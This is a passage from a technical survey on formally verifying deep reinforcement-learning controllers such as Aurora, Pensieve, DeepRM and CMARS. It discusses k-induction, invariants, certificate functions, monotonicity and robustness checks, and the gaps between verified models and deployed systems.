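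In Pensieve's download history, for example, suppose that every download takes at most 15 seconds, but the bounds on *S* allow entries of up to 20 seconds. The property is that the second-newest download time never exceeds 15 seconds. This is true because every entry was once the newest, and the newest is always at most 15 seconds. The induction step still fails at *k* = 1, because the solver can start from a state whose newest download took 20 seconds and whose second-newest took 10. That state satisfies the property, but its successor violates it because the 20 moves into second place. The query does not exclude the first state, even though no real run contains it.

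At *k* = 2, two states that are not bad must come before the bad one. The newest entry of the middle state comes from a transition, so it is at most 15, and the query is UNSAT. A SAT answer to the induction step is therefore inconclusive unless the sequence starts in an initial state. Raising *k* excludes more unreachable starting points, but each increment adds another copy of the network to the query.

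Induction helps with safety properties only when runs begin in a restricted set of states, as they do for Pensieve. Aurora's runs may start in any state, so verifying its safety properties does not require induction.

### Induction for liveness properties

For liveness, Amir and colleagues use one query:

∃ *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ: *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*s*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*s*ₖ).

This is the bounded liveness formula with *l* = 1 and without the initial condition. UNSAT means that *k* consecutive non-good states cannot occur anywhere, so every run that lasts long enough reaches a good state. The proof needs no base case. Because the query does not require any state to recur, UNSAT also rules out endless runs that never reach a good state and never repeat a state, which the cycle formula misses.

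The result guarantees that any *k* consecutive states include a good one, however long the run has already lasted. This is stronger than guaranteeing that the system eventually reaches a good state, which sets no limit on how long that takes.

The toy network shows how such a proof works. Suppose that after a positive output each input must rise by at least 0.1 until it reaches 1, and that a state is good if the output is zero or less. Both inputs start at −1 or more, so after ten rises both are at least 0, and the weighted sum of neuron *a*, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 1, is at least 1. But the output is at most 4 − 5*a*, as shown earlier, so it can be positive only if this sum is below 0.8. Eleven positive outputs in a row are therefore impossible.

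A solver would finish one step earlier, at *k* = 10. After nine rises both inputs are at least −0.1, and a slightly longer calculation shows that the output is negative for all such inputs, so the query is UNSAT. At *k* = 9 it is still SAT, because a run that starts at (−1, −1) and rises by exactly 0.1 each time produces the outputs 1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3, 3.4, 3 and 1 before the output turns negative.

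Some true liveness properties have no such deadline, and k-induction cannot prove them. For example, a system might start with any positive number and double it at every step, with a state counted as good if the number is at least 1. Every run eventually reaches a good state, but a run that starts at 2⁻ᵏ spends its first *k* states below 1, so the query is SAT for every *k*.

### Alternating between search and proof

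Nobody knows in advance whether a property is true, so whiRL 2.0 alternates between trying to refute it and trying to prove it. Starting with *k* = 1, it runs a bounded search. A SAT answer refutes the property, at least in the model. Otherwise, it runs the k-induction query, and an UNSAT answer proves the property. If neither query is conclusive, the tool raises *k* by one and repeats both, until it reaches a time limit.

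Reaching the limit gives no evidence about whether the property holds. The property is true in the doubling example and false in the toy environment where inputs may rise by ever smaller amounts, but in both cases the tool would find no loop and the k-induction query would stay SAT.

### Invariants

Instead of raising *k*, one can add the missing fact about reachable states. Eliyahu and colleagues define an invariant as a condition φ that holds in every initial state and that every transition preserves:

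*I*(*x*) ⇒ φ(*x*) and φ(*x*) ∧ *T*(*x*, *x*′) ⇒ φ(*x*′).

If no bad state satisfies φ, no run can reach a bad state. In the download example, "the two newest download times are at most 15 seconds" is an invariant that directly implies the property. A solver can check it by considering only one transition, which takes much less computation than checking many joined copies of a network.

Finding a useful φ is the hard part. Amir and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general, so no program can solve every case. They offer a semi-automatic search. The user chooses some inputs or the output, and whiRL 2.0 searches for the bound at which a query changes from SAT to UNSAT.

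Their first algorithm measures how strongly Aurora can cut its rate under excellent conditions. The definition of these conditions is the same as in the whiRL 1.0 study, but the user chooses the latency tolerance ε. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a very low output −*M*, assumed to be impossible, and the output 0.
2. It takes the midpoint *m* and asks the solver whether any state in the permitted range gives an output of *m* or less.
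3. After a SAT answer, *m* replaces the upper end of the interval. After an UNSAT answer, it replaces the lower end.
4. It stops when the interval is shorter than a chosen precision η, and returns the lower end.

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries are enough when *M* = 10 and η = 0.01. The search took a few seconds, but Amir and colleagues do not report the bound it found.

The second algorithm applies the same idea to an input. It keeps the latency conditions but lets all ten sending ratios range from *L* to an upper limit *P* chosen by the user. It then searches, to a precision of 1, for a value of *L* above which Aurora always lowers its rate. If *P* is 9 and the query is SAT for *L* = 5, UNSAT for 7 and SAT for 6, the algorithm returns 7. Aurora would then always slow down when all ten sending ratios are between 7 and 9. At those ratios, at least six of every seven packets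 are lost.

Binary search is valid here because raising *L* only removes histories, so a query that is UNSAT for one value of *L* stays UNSAT for all higher ones. The result only covers ratios up to *P*, so a history with a ratio of 12, which is outside the range, might still lead Aurora to hold its rate.

Both algorithms, as printed, have a small gap because they never test the end of the interval that they assume to be UNSAT. If Aurora's output could fall below −*M*, every query in the first algorithm would return SAT, and the algorithm would return −*M* as a bound even though it does not hold. The second algorithm would likewise return *P* even if Aurora sometimes held its rate when all ten ratios equal *P*. One extra query at the start of each algorithm would fix the problem.

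Amir and colleagues call the resulting bounds invariants, but they are facts about a single decision. An invariant in the strict sense separates the states that runs can reach from those they cannot. The first algorithm instead finds that no state combines excellent conditions with an output of *b* or less. This holds for every state in *S*, reachable or not, so transitions preserve it trivially. Transitions do not preserve the range that the second algorithm finds, because a history with all its ratios between 7 and 9 can be followed by an interval without loss.

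A bound on each decision can still allow the sending rate to fall sharply over a long run. Suppose that the first algorithm returned −0.5 and that the damping constant α is 0.01, as in Custard. Each decision could then divide the sending rate by at most 1.005, but 1,000 reductions of that size in a row would leave the sender with less than one per cent of its original rate. A proof that Aurora eventually speeds up would exclude such a run.

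The bounds are still useful for describing a controller, because they measure how badly it can violate a property, not just whether it can. Amir and colleagues used them to show that controllers with similar rewards can respond to loss in different ways.

### Leaving inputs out of the question

whiRL 2.0 also lets the user mark inputs that seem irrelevant to a property. The tool then ignores their actual values, which turns each state of the simplified model into a whole set of original states. One set can follow another if any of its members can follow any member of the other. This is an over-approximation, so an UNSAT answer carries over to the original model. If a counterexample turns out to be spurious, the tool returns to the original query.

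For Aurora, such a query could show that a property holds whatever the five oldest intervals contain, and so depends only on the newest five. In their study of DeepRM, Amir and colleagues let each input for processor and memory use take any value from 0 to 1. The query is no smaller, because the network keeps all its neurons, but it covers every level of use, whereas the earlier studies had fixed a level for each property.

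### What whiRL 2.0 proved

Amir and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop computer with six processor cores. They obtained these proofs:

| System | What the solver ruled out | *k* | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, eventual increase | two decisions in a row under excellent conditions, neither of which raises the rate | 2 | a few seconds |
| Aurora, eventual decrease | five decisions in a row under heavy loss, none of which lowers the rate | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
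| Pensieve, property 2 | a choice of the highest bitrate in certain states with slow downloads | 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | a score for "wait" at least as high as the score for job 2, with five identical jobs in the queue | single decision | a few seconds |

The eventual-decrease property best shows what induction adds. The proof at *k* = 5 makes the unfinished whiRL 1.0 searches for longer loops unnecessary, because any loop without a decrease could repeat until it produced five decisions in a row without one. The proof also rules out endless runs without a decrease that never return to an earlier state.

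The proven property is narrower than the phrase "eventually slows down" suggests. Loss must be heavy in all ten intervals of a state's history, so five consecutive states that meet this condition span 14 intervals. If the loss drops below half in one interval, the condition does not apply to the ten histories that contain it. The proof also permits four increases for every decrease, so the rate can still grow overall.

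For Pensieve, Amir and colleagues report that property 2 holds under "certain, realistic, assumptions". The assumptions they name are that each chunk lasts four seconds and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The formal version in their appendix is much more restrictive:

- All eight download times in the history are equal, and they take only the values 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and so on up to 15.0 seconds.
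- The buffer holds exactly four seconds of video.
- The last chunk had the second-lowest bitrate.
- The throughput is the chunk's size divided by its download time.
- The number of remaining chunks can take any value in its range.

Read literally, this leaves one input free for each of 111 download times. It does not cover a history in which one chunk took five seconds and the next took six, or a steady download time of 4.05 seconds.

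The conclusion is also weaker. Eliyahu and colleagues had asked whether Pensieve eventually chooses the lowest bitrate on a slow connection, but the appendix requires only that it does not choose the highest. A controller that requested the second-highest bitrate would pass.

The Pensieve proof also covers only single decisions, not a whole video, although Amir and colleagues obtained it with their induction module. At *k* = 1 the query contains no transitions, so it checks each state on its own. Once Pensieve requests a chunk at anything other than the second-lowest bitrate, the next state is outside the verified set.

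The DeepRM result also concerns single decisions, but it covers far more states. When the queue contains five identical jobs, all small or all large, the network scores "start job 2" above "wait" at every level of resource use. It therefore never waits, even when the cluster is full, so it breaks the two rules for a full cluster every time and not just in the counterexamples found earlier. The proof does not show that DeepRM always picks job 2, because another job could score higher.

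This proof also bears on the confusion over which DeepRM property held in 2021. It covers a half-used cluster with five small jobs waiting, the same situation as in Eliyahu and colleagues' property 1. If both studies used the same network, property 1 did hold, and the earlier paper's mistake is in its description of the property, not in the number. The comparison with the 2019 results had suggested the opposite.

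### The conflict over Aurora's eventual increase

The remaining result contradicts an earlier one. Eliyahu and colleagues reported a loop at *k* = 2 in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum. Amir and colleagues report a proof that Aurora always eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions, and they write that they used the earlier paper's formulation of the property.

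The two claims cannot both be true of the same network in the same model. A loop without a good state can repeat forever, so it produces *k* non-good states in a row for every *k*, and the k-induction query would always be SAT. Yet the two papers share some authors, concern the same controller and appeared within months of each other.

One possible explanation is that Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually changes its rate, but described this as an eventual increase. They say that earlier work had formulated both of their liveness properties but could not verify them. That fits "Aurora eventually changes its rate" and "Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss", because whiRL 1.0 had found no violation of either. It does not fit the eventual increase, which whiRL 1.0 had refuted. However, their appendix explicitly requires an output above zero, while an eventual change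 would also allow negative outputs.

They may also have understood the earlier counterexample differently. When they introduce the search for the largest rate cut, they write that previous work had shown a violation of the safety property "Aurora does not lower its rate under excellent conditions". A single cut followed by an increase would violate this property and still be compatible with their proof, but Eliyahu and colleagues describe repeated cuts.

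The slides for the 2021 talk do not resolve the question. In them, Amir and colleagues list eventual change and eventual increase as separate properties and put *k* = 2 beside eventual increase. But the violation reported in the earlier paper and the proof claimed in the later one are both at *k* = 2.

The two papers may instead have used different networks or tolerances. Both teams worked with retrained versions of Aurora, and Amir and colleagues trained several for their study, so the proof might apply to a different network from the one with the loop. The earlier paper used a tolerance of 0.01 for latency, while the later one doesn't give a value for ε. A smaller ε could exclude a loop near the edge of the permitted range, but not one with constant minimal latency, which satisfies the condition for every ε.

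The published descriptions do not show which explanation is right, but running the network once on a history with constant minimal latency and no loss would narrow the possibilities. This state can follow itself, so the proof holds only if the output there is positive. The test could start from the archived code, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), which comes with the original experiments. A negative output would refute the claimed proof for that network. A positive one would suggest that the earlier loop came from another network or involved fluctuating latency. Until someone runs this test, it would be unwise to treat Aurora's eventual increase as proved.

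### Certificate functions

Control theory provides another route to proofs for runs of any length. Someone supplies a function *V* that assigns a number to every state, and a solver checks how *V* changes over one transition. For safety, *V* is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

- *V* is zero or less in every initial state.
- *V* is above zero in every bad state.
- No transition leads from a state where *V* is zero or less to one where it is above zero.

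The condition "*V* is zero or less" is then an invariant in the strict sense, and it excludes every bad state.

A liveness proof needs a function *V* like those the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov used to study stability. *V* has an upper limit, is above zero in every non-good state, and falls by at least a fixed amount in each transition from such a state. *V* cannot keep falling by that amount and stay above zero, so every run that continues must reach a good state.

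The toy environment with rises of at least 0.1 has a simple certificate, *V* = −0.2 − *x*₁ − 2*x*₂. *V* equals 0.8 minus the weighted sum of neuron *a*, so it is above zero whenever the output is positive. Each step from a state with a positive output raises *x*₂ by at least 0.1 and never lowers *x*₁, so *V* falls by at least 0.2. Since *V* starts at 2.8 or less, at most 14 positive outputs can occur in a row. k-induction gave the exact maximum of nine, but the solver had to join ten copies of the network to prove it, while checking the certificate takes only one copy.

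In principle, the two methods can prove the same liveness properties when runs may start anywhere. A certificate limits the number of consecutive non-good states, so k-induction succeeds once *k* exceeds that limit. Conversely, if k-induction succeeds, one can define *V* as the length of the longest stretch of non-good states starting from the current state, which falls by at least one at every step. But this *V* may be very complicated, and a certificate saves computation only if someone finds a simple one. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as *V*. The solver then has to handle the controller and two copies of *V*, one each for the states before and after the transition.

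*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) combines Lyapunov and barrier certificates for learned controllers. Much of the earlier research it cites concerns physical systems, including self-driving cars and aerospace vehicles. Physical systems suit the method because equations of motion tie the next state closely to the current state and the controller's action, so the controller can steadily reduce a quantity such as the distance from a target.

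Aurora's published transition relation does not link the sending rate to loss or latency, so slowing down need not reduce either. A model of the network path that includes a capacity and a queue, like the one in CCAC, would provide better candidates for *V*, such as queue length or the unused share of the link.

Checking a certificate can be difficult even for very small networks. In the 2026 solver competition, for example, PyRAT failed on most of the quadrotor queries, which test whether a Lyapunov function keeps decreasing throughout a region of states.

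## How properties are chosen and how many situations they cover

whiRL's proofs about Aurora under excellent conditions cover only a small set of states. Conditions count as excellent only if, in all ten intervals, latency is nearly constant and within 1% of its minimum and no packets are lost. On a path with a minimum latency of 50 milliseconds, latency can therefore rise by at most half a millisecond. The emulated links in Custard's tests had two to three milliseconds of noise, so even an idle link of that kind would not count as excellent.

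Aurora's other two properties concern heavy loss, which starts at a sending ratio of 2, where half the packets are lost. None of the four properties applies to a link that loses some packets but fewer than half, although most links that lose packets fall in this range.

Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc". They suggest repeating a query with different constants to see where a property stops holding, a search that whiRL 2.0 later partly automated. But if the new constants make the property cover more situations, someone still has to know what the controller should do in them.

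### Why controllers come without a specification

In supervised learning, a specification can start from the right answers that a data set lists for many inputs. Reinforcement learning supplies only rewards, and Zangooei and colleagues point out that nobody knows the best action in a given state before training.

Often nobody can tell from the state alone which action is right, because that depends on later network throughput. Suppose that Pensieve has ten seconds of video in the buffer and selects a chunk at 1,850 kilobits per second, which contains 7.4 megabits. At a throughput of 2,000 kilobits per second, the chunk arrives in 3.7 seconds and the choice was good. If throughput falls to 600 kilobits per second, the download takes more than 12 seconds, so the buffer runs out and the picture freezes. The state is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on that state can't specify the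 right bitrate.

Experts therefore write rules for states in which the right action is obvious. For Pensieve, Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately chose such states, with very good or very poor network conditions. Computing time only partly explains why whiRL's properties are narrow, since a faster solver would not determine what Pensieve should do on a mediocre connection.

### Guarantees around two chosen states

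Dethise and colleagues tried to make properties easier to write for network operators who know nothing about verification. Operators using their tool build properties from a few kinds of statement: an input is constant, lies in a range or comes from a list of values, and a certain output is the largest. The tool translates these statements and the neural network into a mixed-integer program.

To measure how easily Pensieve's decision can be changed, the tool takes a chosen state and searches for the smallest change, as a share of each input's range, that alters the selected bitrate. In an artificial state with constant throughput, this was 8.1% when all the inputs could change at once and 33.5% when only the buffer level could. In a state from the test data where Pensieve's decision was close, the figures were 4.2% and 14.0%. Each calculation took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes.

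In both states, Pensieve would also have chosen the same bitrate whatever the input values for the size of the next chunk, even if the 750-kilobit version had been as large as the 4,300-kilobit one. An operator would want to know this, but two states are too few to show that Pensieve ignores chunk sizes in general.

Another of their results covers far more situations. Other researchers had noticed in recorded traces that Pensieve rarely chose 1,200 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues proved that this bitrate never has the highest score when the last four throughput measurements all equal 1,200, whatever values the other 21 inputs take. A version of Pensieve that always picks the highest-scoring bitrate therefore never chooses 1,200 under these conditions, even though they seem ideal for it. The original may still choose it occasionally, because it chooses at random according to the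 scores.

### Are the earlier properties only points?

Zangooei and colleagues argue that earlier tools could check only "point properties", in which the state and the expected action are fixed constants. In their example, an expert picks three states for a controller with two inputs and checks that changing each input by up to 0.1 does not alter the action. These checks cover 4% of the area in which the controller operates, and a fault anywhere else goes unnoticed. With more inputs, the share covered becomes much smaller.

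The label fits the two states Dethise and colleagues chose and the Pensieve proof in whiRL 2.0, which fixed nearly every input for each of 111 download times. It does not fit the result about 1,200 kilobits per second, which leaves 21 inputs free, or whiRL's Aurora queries, in which at least 20 of the 30 inputs vary. Some of whiRL's ranges are wide. Under heavy loss the sending ratio has no upper limit, and for Pensieve's rule about fast networks the buffer may hold four seconds or more of video. These properties cover boxes in the state space, most of them small and near its edge.

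Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) write in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* that earlier work focuses on what the output should be in a restricted part of the input space, and does not study how the output changes when the input changes. Properties about changes are useful because they can be specified without knowing the right output for any particular state. For example, an expert who cannot say which bitrate suits a mediocre connection can still say that a slightly faster connection is no reason to choose a much lower bitrate.

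### Comparing two decisions by the same controller

diffRL, the 2026 framework, expresses such expectations in one formula. Let π be the controller, *X* a range of states and *s* a small change to the state, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The property is

*f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *d* for every *x* in *X* and every permitted *s*.

The function *f* measures how the two actions differ, and *d* is the tolerance. Zangooei and colleagues call this a symbolic property because *x* remains a variable instead of a chosen state. They use two versions of it:

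- Robustness lets every input change by at most ε in either direction and sets *f*(*y*, *z*) = |*y* − *z*|. Small measurement errors must not change the action much.
- Monotonicity lets one input rise by at most ε and keeps the others fixed. If the action should rise with that input, *f*(*y*, *z*) = *y* − *z*, so the property limits how far the action may fall.

The paper's general formula has *z* − *y* for the rising case, which would limit increases instead, but the queries test the right direction.

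Robustness properties need some tolerance for changes in the action. A controller that uses more than one action must switch somewhere, and at that boundary the smallest change in the input alters the action. A tolerance below one level would therefore fail every controller except one that always chooses the same action. Monotonicity needs no tolerance, because a switch in the expected direction does not violate it, and the 2023 workshop paper allowed none.

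### Splitting the question by pairs of actions

The solver receives two copies of the network, as in a bounded search over two steps, but the copies are linked by *x* + *s* instead of the transition relation. Pensieve is difficult to check this way because its action is whichever of six outputs is largest, and solvers work best when they know in advance which output that is.

In 2023, Zangooei and colleagues used extra integer variables to encode the choice of the largest output. The specialised solvers' interfaces did not accept these variables, so only Gurobi could answer the queries. Gurobi took 0.87 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, but hours for wider networks.

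diffRL instead asks a separate question about each forbidden pair of actions. In the Pensieve experiments, the controller breaks a monotonicity property if a small rise in one input lowers the bitrate by three levels or more. That leaves six forbidden pairs:

| Bitrate chosen at *x* (kbit/s) | Forbidden bitrates at *x* + *s* |
|---|---|
| 4,300 | 300, 750, 1,200 |
| 2,850 | 300, 750 |
| 1,850 | 300 |
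| 1,200 or lower | none |

For the pair 4,300 and 300, the solver searches for an *x* and an *s* such that the output for 4,300 is the largest in the first copy and the output for 300 is the largest in the second. These two conditions amount to ten linear inequalities, five per copy, which any of the solvers can handle. Robustness forbids jumps in either direction, so it requires 12 queries.

Checking each forbidden pair separately is equivalent to checking the whole property, because the property fails exactly when at least one forbidden pair is possible. Proving the property therefore requires an UNSAT result for every pair, so it remains unproved if even one query times out.

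The tolerance allows Pensieve to respond to a faster connection by cutting its bitrate by more than half, from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second. Forbidding every decrease would take 15 queries instead of six.

### CMARS: many proved queries, no proved property

CMARS, a controller for mobile networks, decides how many blocks of radio capacity to give to a slice, which is a group of users with a guaranteed level of service. It should not give the slice much more capacity when other slices need more, or much less when the slice's own signal gets worse. It should also be robust, meaning that small changes to any of its inputs should not change the allocation much.

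The 2023 paper tested a network with one hidden layer and 30 possible allocations. Of the rules it checked, only the one about a worsening signal held. A change of 0.0001 in the inputs, which run from 0 to 1, could shift the allocation by 16 blocks.

The 2026 study used four larger networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer. It allowed changes of up to 0.01 and counted a shift of about half the available blocks (8 of 15 or 16 of 30) as a violation. Each query had a ten-minute limit. The table shows Gurobi's results in the order proved, violated and unresolved, using counts from Zangooei and colleagues.

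| Hidden layers | Possible allocations | Robustness queries | Queries for each monotonicity property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 42 / 14 / 0 | 21 / 7 / 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 208 / 2 / 0 | 104 / 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 / 24 / 32 | 0 / 13 / 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 189 / 4 / 17 | 94 / 1 / 10 |

Strictly speaking, all four networks violate all three properties. Zangooei and colleagues conclude that the networks with 30 allocations mostly behave reliably, but the counts don't support this because they are counts of action pairs, not states. If a network never selects a certain allocation, every query involving that allocation is UNSAT, however badly the network behaves otherwise.

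In one of the two violations in the second row, a change of 0.001 raises the allocation drastically, from 3 blocks to 29. This happens under light load, with few devices and no recent breach of the service guarantee, so the extra blocks are mainly wasted. The harm would be greater if another slice suddenly became busy. Searching the whole range is worthwhile because an expert picking states by hand would have little reason to pick this one.

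The network with three layers and 15 allocations did worst, with no queries proved, so a deeper network can be less robust than a shallower one. Depth was not necessarily the cause, because the deeper network with 30 allocations did well and the study reports only one trained network of each kind.

No solver was best in every setting. With two layers and 15 allocations, Gurobi resolved all 56 robustness queries, while Marabou left 31 unresolved. With three layers and 15 allocations, Marabou found violations in 41 of the 56 queries, Gurobi in 24 and α,β-CROWN in 17, so a team using only Gurobi would have missed at least 17 of the violations Marabou found.

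### Aurora: proofs for the middle of the range

For Aurora, Zangooei and colleagues used a history of three intervals, which gives nine inputs. They checked that the controller does not switch from speeding up to slowing down when the share of acknowledged packets rises slightly or when the latency ratio falls slightly. For robustness, they required that a small change to any inputs not cause a switch in either direction.

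In this version of Aurora, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, and the sender draws its action from that distribution. A violation requires the mean to move from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, or the reverse. Zangooei and colleagues put the resulting chance of opposite actions at about 40%, but their formula gives 48%. Much of that chance comes from Aurora's own randomness, since two draws with the mean unchanged at 0.25 are positive and then negative 21% of the time.

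The effect of a single violation can be small. If the sender uses the mean itself and the damping constant is 0.01, as in Custard, it may cut its rate by 0.25% instead of raising it by 0.25%. If this happened over many intervals, the difference would become noticeable.

All three solvers proved all three properties when each input stayed within 70% of its range. Over the full range, Gurobi found violations of all three, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN ran out of time. Because there are nine inputs, the proofs cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the volume of the state space.

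The position of this region matters even more, because diffRL keeps the middle of each range and cuts off both ends. A latency ratio cannot be lower than 1, and the share of acknowledged packets cannot exceed 1, so a quiet link without loss lies at one end of both ranges. If the ranges stop at these natural limits, the proofs leave out quiet links, which are what whiRL's "excellent conditions" describe. Since the solvers ruled out violations in the middle, every violation that Gurobi found must involve at least one input near an end of its range.

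### Pensieve: smaller networks are easier to check

For Pensieve, the two monotonicity properties limit how far the bitrate may fall when measured throughput rises or when the buffer contains more video. Marabou could not read the network's structure, so only Gurobi and α,β-CROWN were used. They settled most queries when each input covered 60% to 80% of its range, but more queries timed out as the ranges approached full width. If all 25 inputs vary, covering 80% of each range covers only about 0.4% of the input space's volume. The 60% setting also leaves out the lowest fifth of the buffer range, where a mistake is most likely to freeze the video.

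A network with 27,142 parameters earned nearly the same reward throughout training as one with 103,174, but left about 45% fewer queries unresolved on the throughput property. Using two solvers helped more with the large network, where about 60% of the resolved queries were answered by one solver but not the other, compared with 35% for the small network. Developers who intend to verify a controller therefore have good reason to try a smaller network first.

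Training also affected how hard the queries were, as the share left unresolved varied between training stages of the same network. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that later versions have more complicated boundaries between actions. Two networks of equal size can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify.

### What a monotonicity proof says about performance

Passing monotonicity and robustness checks does not by itself show that a controller works well. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a controller with a constant output passes every such check. A Pensieve that always requests 300 kilobits per second satisfies all three of its properties. An Aurora whose mean output is always −1 also satisfies all three of its own, even though it gives up its bandwidth on every link. That behavior would violate whiRL's second Aurora property.

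To address this, they apply the checks to controllers that already earn high rewards. This rules out a controller whose output is constant under the training conditions, where the reward was measured, but a controller could still work well there and be too cautious to be useful on unfamiliar links.

An exact monotonicity property would be more informative, because one could combine it with a single test. Suppose Pensieve chooses its highest bitrate, 4,300 kilobits per second, in some state and provably never lowers its choice when throughput rises. It must then choose 4,300 in every state that differs only in having higher throughput. One run of the network would show its choice in infinitely many states, and the expert would have to know the right action in only one of them.

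This argument fails for diffRL because its tolerance allows the bitrate to drop by up to two levels with each small rise in throughput, and these drops can add up. A controller could go from 4,300 to 1,850, then to 750 and finally to 300 while throughput rises by a total of 0.03, without breaking the rule for rises of up to 0.01.

Zangooei and colleagues hope to find properties automatically. A program would search recorded states for inputs that consistently push the controller's output in one direction, then propose that relationship as a property. This could save work, but the proposed properties would come from the controller's own behaviour. If Aurora had learned to send faster when losses rise, the program would propose that behaviour as a requirement, and an expert would still have to reject it.

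Many properties operators care about depend on more than one or two decisions. Whether two Aurora senders divide a link fairly depends on how each responds to the queue that the other creates. Even a single sender that passes all the checks, with every decision monotonic and robust, can repeatedly speed up until the queue fills and slow down until it drains, so that the user's connection alternates between fast and slow.

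## Differences between the verified model and the deployed system

A solver's answer applies to the network file and conditions it is given. The program that sends data or requests video may run a different network, choose actions at random, override some of them and round every number. Any of these differences, in addition to errors in the transition relation, can cause a property that was correctly proved for the model to fail in the running system.

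Differences between the verified model and the deployed system affect counterexamples less than proofs, because counterexamples are easy to recheck. An engineer can feed the 30 numbers of an Aurora counterexample to the deployed controller and see whether it makes the same mistake. A proof covers infinitely many states, so test runs cannot confirm that it still holds after a change.

### Stand-in networks, conversions and retraining

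Kazak and colleagues verified a version of Custard retrained with ReLU activations in place of tanh, and Eliyahu and colleagues did the same with Aurora. Both retrained versions earned rewards similar to those of the originals.

Similar reward is weak evidence of similar behaviour. Suppose histories of ten intervals with heavy loss make up one in 10,000 of the states a sender meets in training, and one of two networks speeds up in these states, losing 10 points of reward each time. Its average reward is only 0.001 points lower, a difference too small to notice, but only one of the networks satisfies whiRL's third Aurora property. A solver is most useful for checking properties about rare states, where average reward is the weakest evidence of how a network behaves.

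Proofs and counterexamples found for a substitute network may not hold for the original. Anyone can check Aurora's counterexamples by running the original network on them, because it takes the same inputs, but there is no similar test for the proofs.

In principle, a solver could compare the two networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs of two networks to differ by at most ε on the same input. If the stand-in's output under heavy loss is always −0.1 or lower and the original never differs from it by more than 0.05, the original's output is always −0.05 or lower, so it slows down too. But a solver that handles tanh well enough to prove this could verify the original directly. Now that Marabou accepts smooth functions, there is little reason to keep the stand-in.

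Converting a network to another file format can also change it. DeepRM's network was originally a model for the software library Theano, and Eliyahu and colleagues converted it to TensorFlow. Most current solvers read a format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to it as largely manual and unverified. The ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in one sentence, without a formula. The risk is minor for a small network like Aurora's, because comparing the outputs of both versions on a few random inputs would reveal a missing bias or a swapped layer.

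Retraining often makes the deployed network differ from the verified one. A proof applies to one set of weights, and Zangooei and colleagues found that some queries proved safe at one point in Pensieve's training became unsafe later. If a controller keeps learning while in service, each proof applies only until the next update. Compressing the weights to save memory also means the proof no longer applies, even if the developer regards the compressed network as the same controller. After any of these changes, running the network once is enough to check whether an old counterexample still holds, but re-establishing a proof requires a new verification query.

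### The code around the network

Kazak et al. and Eliyahu et al. both warn that some of the systems they studied include "sanity checks", hand-written rules that override the network when its decision may be bad. Neither team included these rules in its queries.

An override can make a counterexample harmless or keep a proof from applying to the deployed system. If the scheduler refuses to start a job that doesn't fit, DeepRM's attempts to start jobs in a full cluster do no harm. Aurora has a minimum sending rate, which is where its sender ended up in the counterexample to whiRL's second property. If a sender at this minimum loses half its packets, the network can produce a negative output at every step, as the later proof of eventual decrease requires, without lowering the sending rate.

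Eliyahu and colleagues suggest writing the override rules into the transition relation, so that the solver checks the whole system. This works for properties that span several decisions. DeepRM's four rules, however, are checked in queries about a single state, which contain no transition, so the override would have to go into the definition of a bad state. The bad state would then be "the cluster is full and the scheduler starts a job", instead of "the cluster is full and the network's output is not 'wait'".

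Other code scales the measurements before they reach the network and translates its output into an action. Cordeiro and colleagues divide a complete proof into three steps:

1. The network has a certain numerical property.
2. Any network with this property makes the right decision once the surrounding code has prepared its input and interpreted its output.
3. Any component that makes the right decisions causes the whole program to meet its requirement.

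The studies of Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM carried out only step 1. The other steps are often short arguments, but they can fail. If a video player reports its buffer in units of ten seconds and the query assumed seconds, a proof about a buffer of "4" concerns 40 seconds of video. The solver cannot detect this mismatch, and a counterexample would describe the wrong situation for the same reason.

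### Controllers that choose at random

The original Pensieve and DeepRM networks assign a probability to each action, and the system samples from these probabilities. For verification, Eliyahu and colleagues trained versions that always choose the action with the highest score.

Replacing a stochastic controller with one that always takes the most likely action can change most of the decisions. With six bitrates, the original may pick the most likely one only about 17% of the time, and a proof about that choice does not cover the other five. A counterexample may also matter less for the original, especially if it is a loop, because a controller that sometimes picks another action will eventually leave a loop that would trap a deterministic one. Eliyahu and colleagues mention this as one benefit of randomness, along with exploring new actions during training.

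One argument for focusing on deterministic controllers is that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic. This is correct, but it does not mean that always taking the most probable action of an imperfect randomized policy gives a good deterministic one. The theorem also assumes that the controller has access to the complete state of its environment, whereas a sender has only its own measurements.

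One version of Aurora also adds randomness by drawing its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. Even if a solver proves that the mean is −0.25 in some state, the sender raises its rate there with a probability of 31%. If the mean stayed at −0.25, the sender would go five decisions without slowing down in about 0.3% of cases. It would eventually slow down with probability 1, so a liveness property can still hold in this weaker form.

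Many safety properties cannot be guaranteed when the deployed system samples its actions from the network's output probabilities. Networks usually compute these probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a probability above zero. No such network can satisfy "never choose the highest bitrate on a slow connection", however well it is trained. A reasonable requirement limits the probability of that choice instead, and probabilistic model checking can calculate bounds on it.

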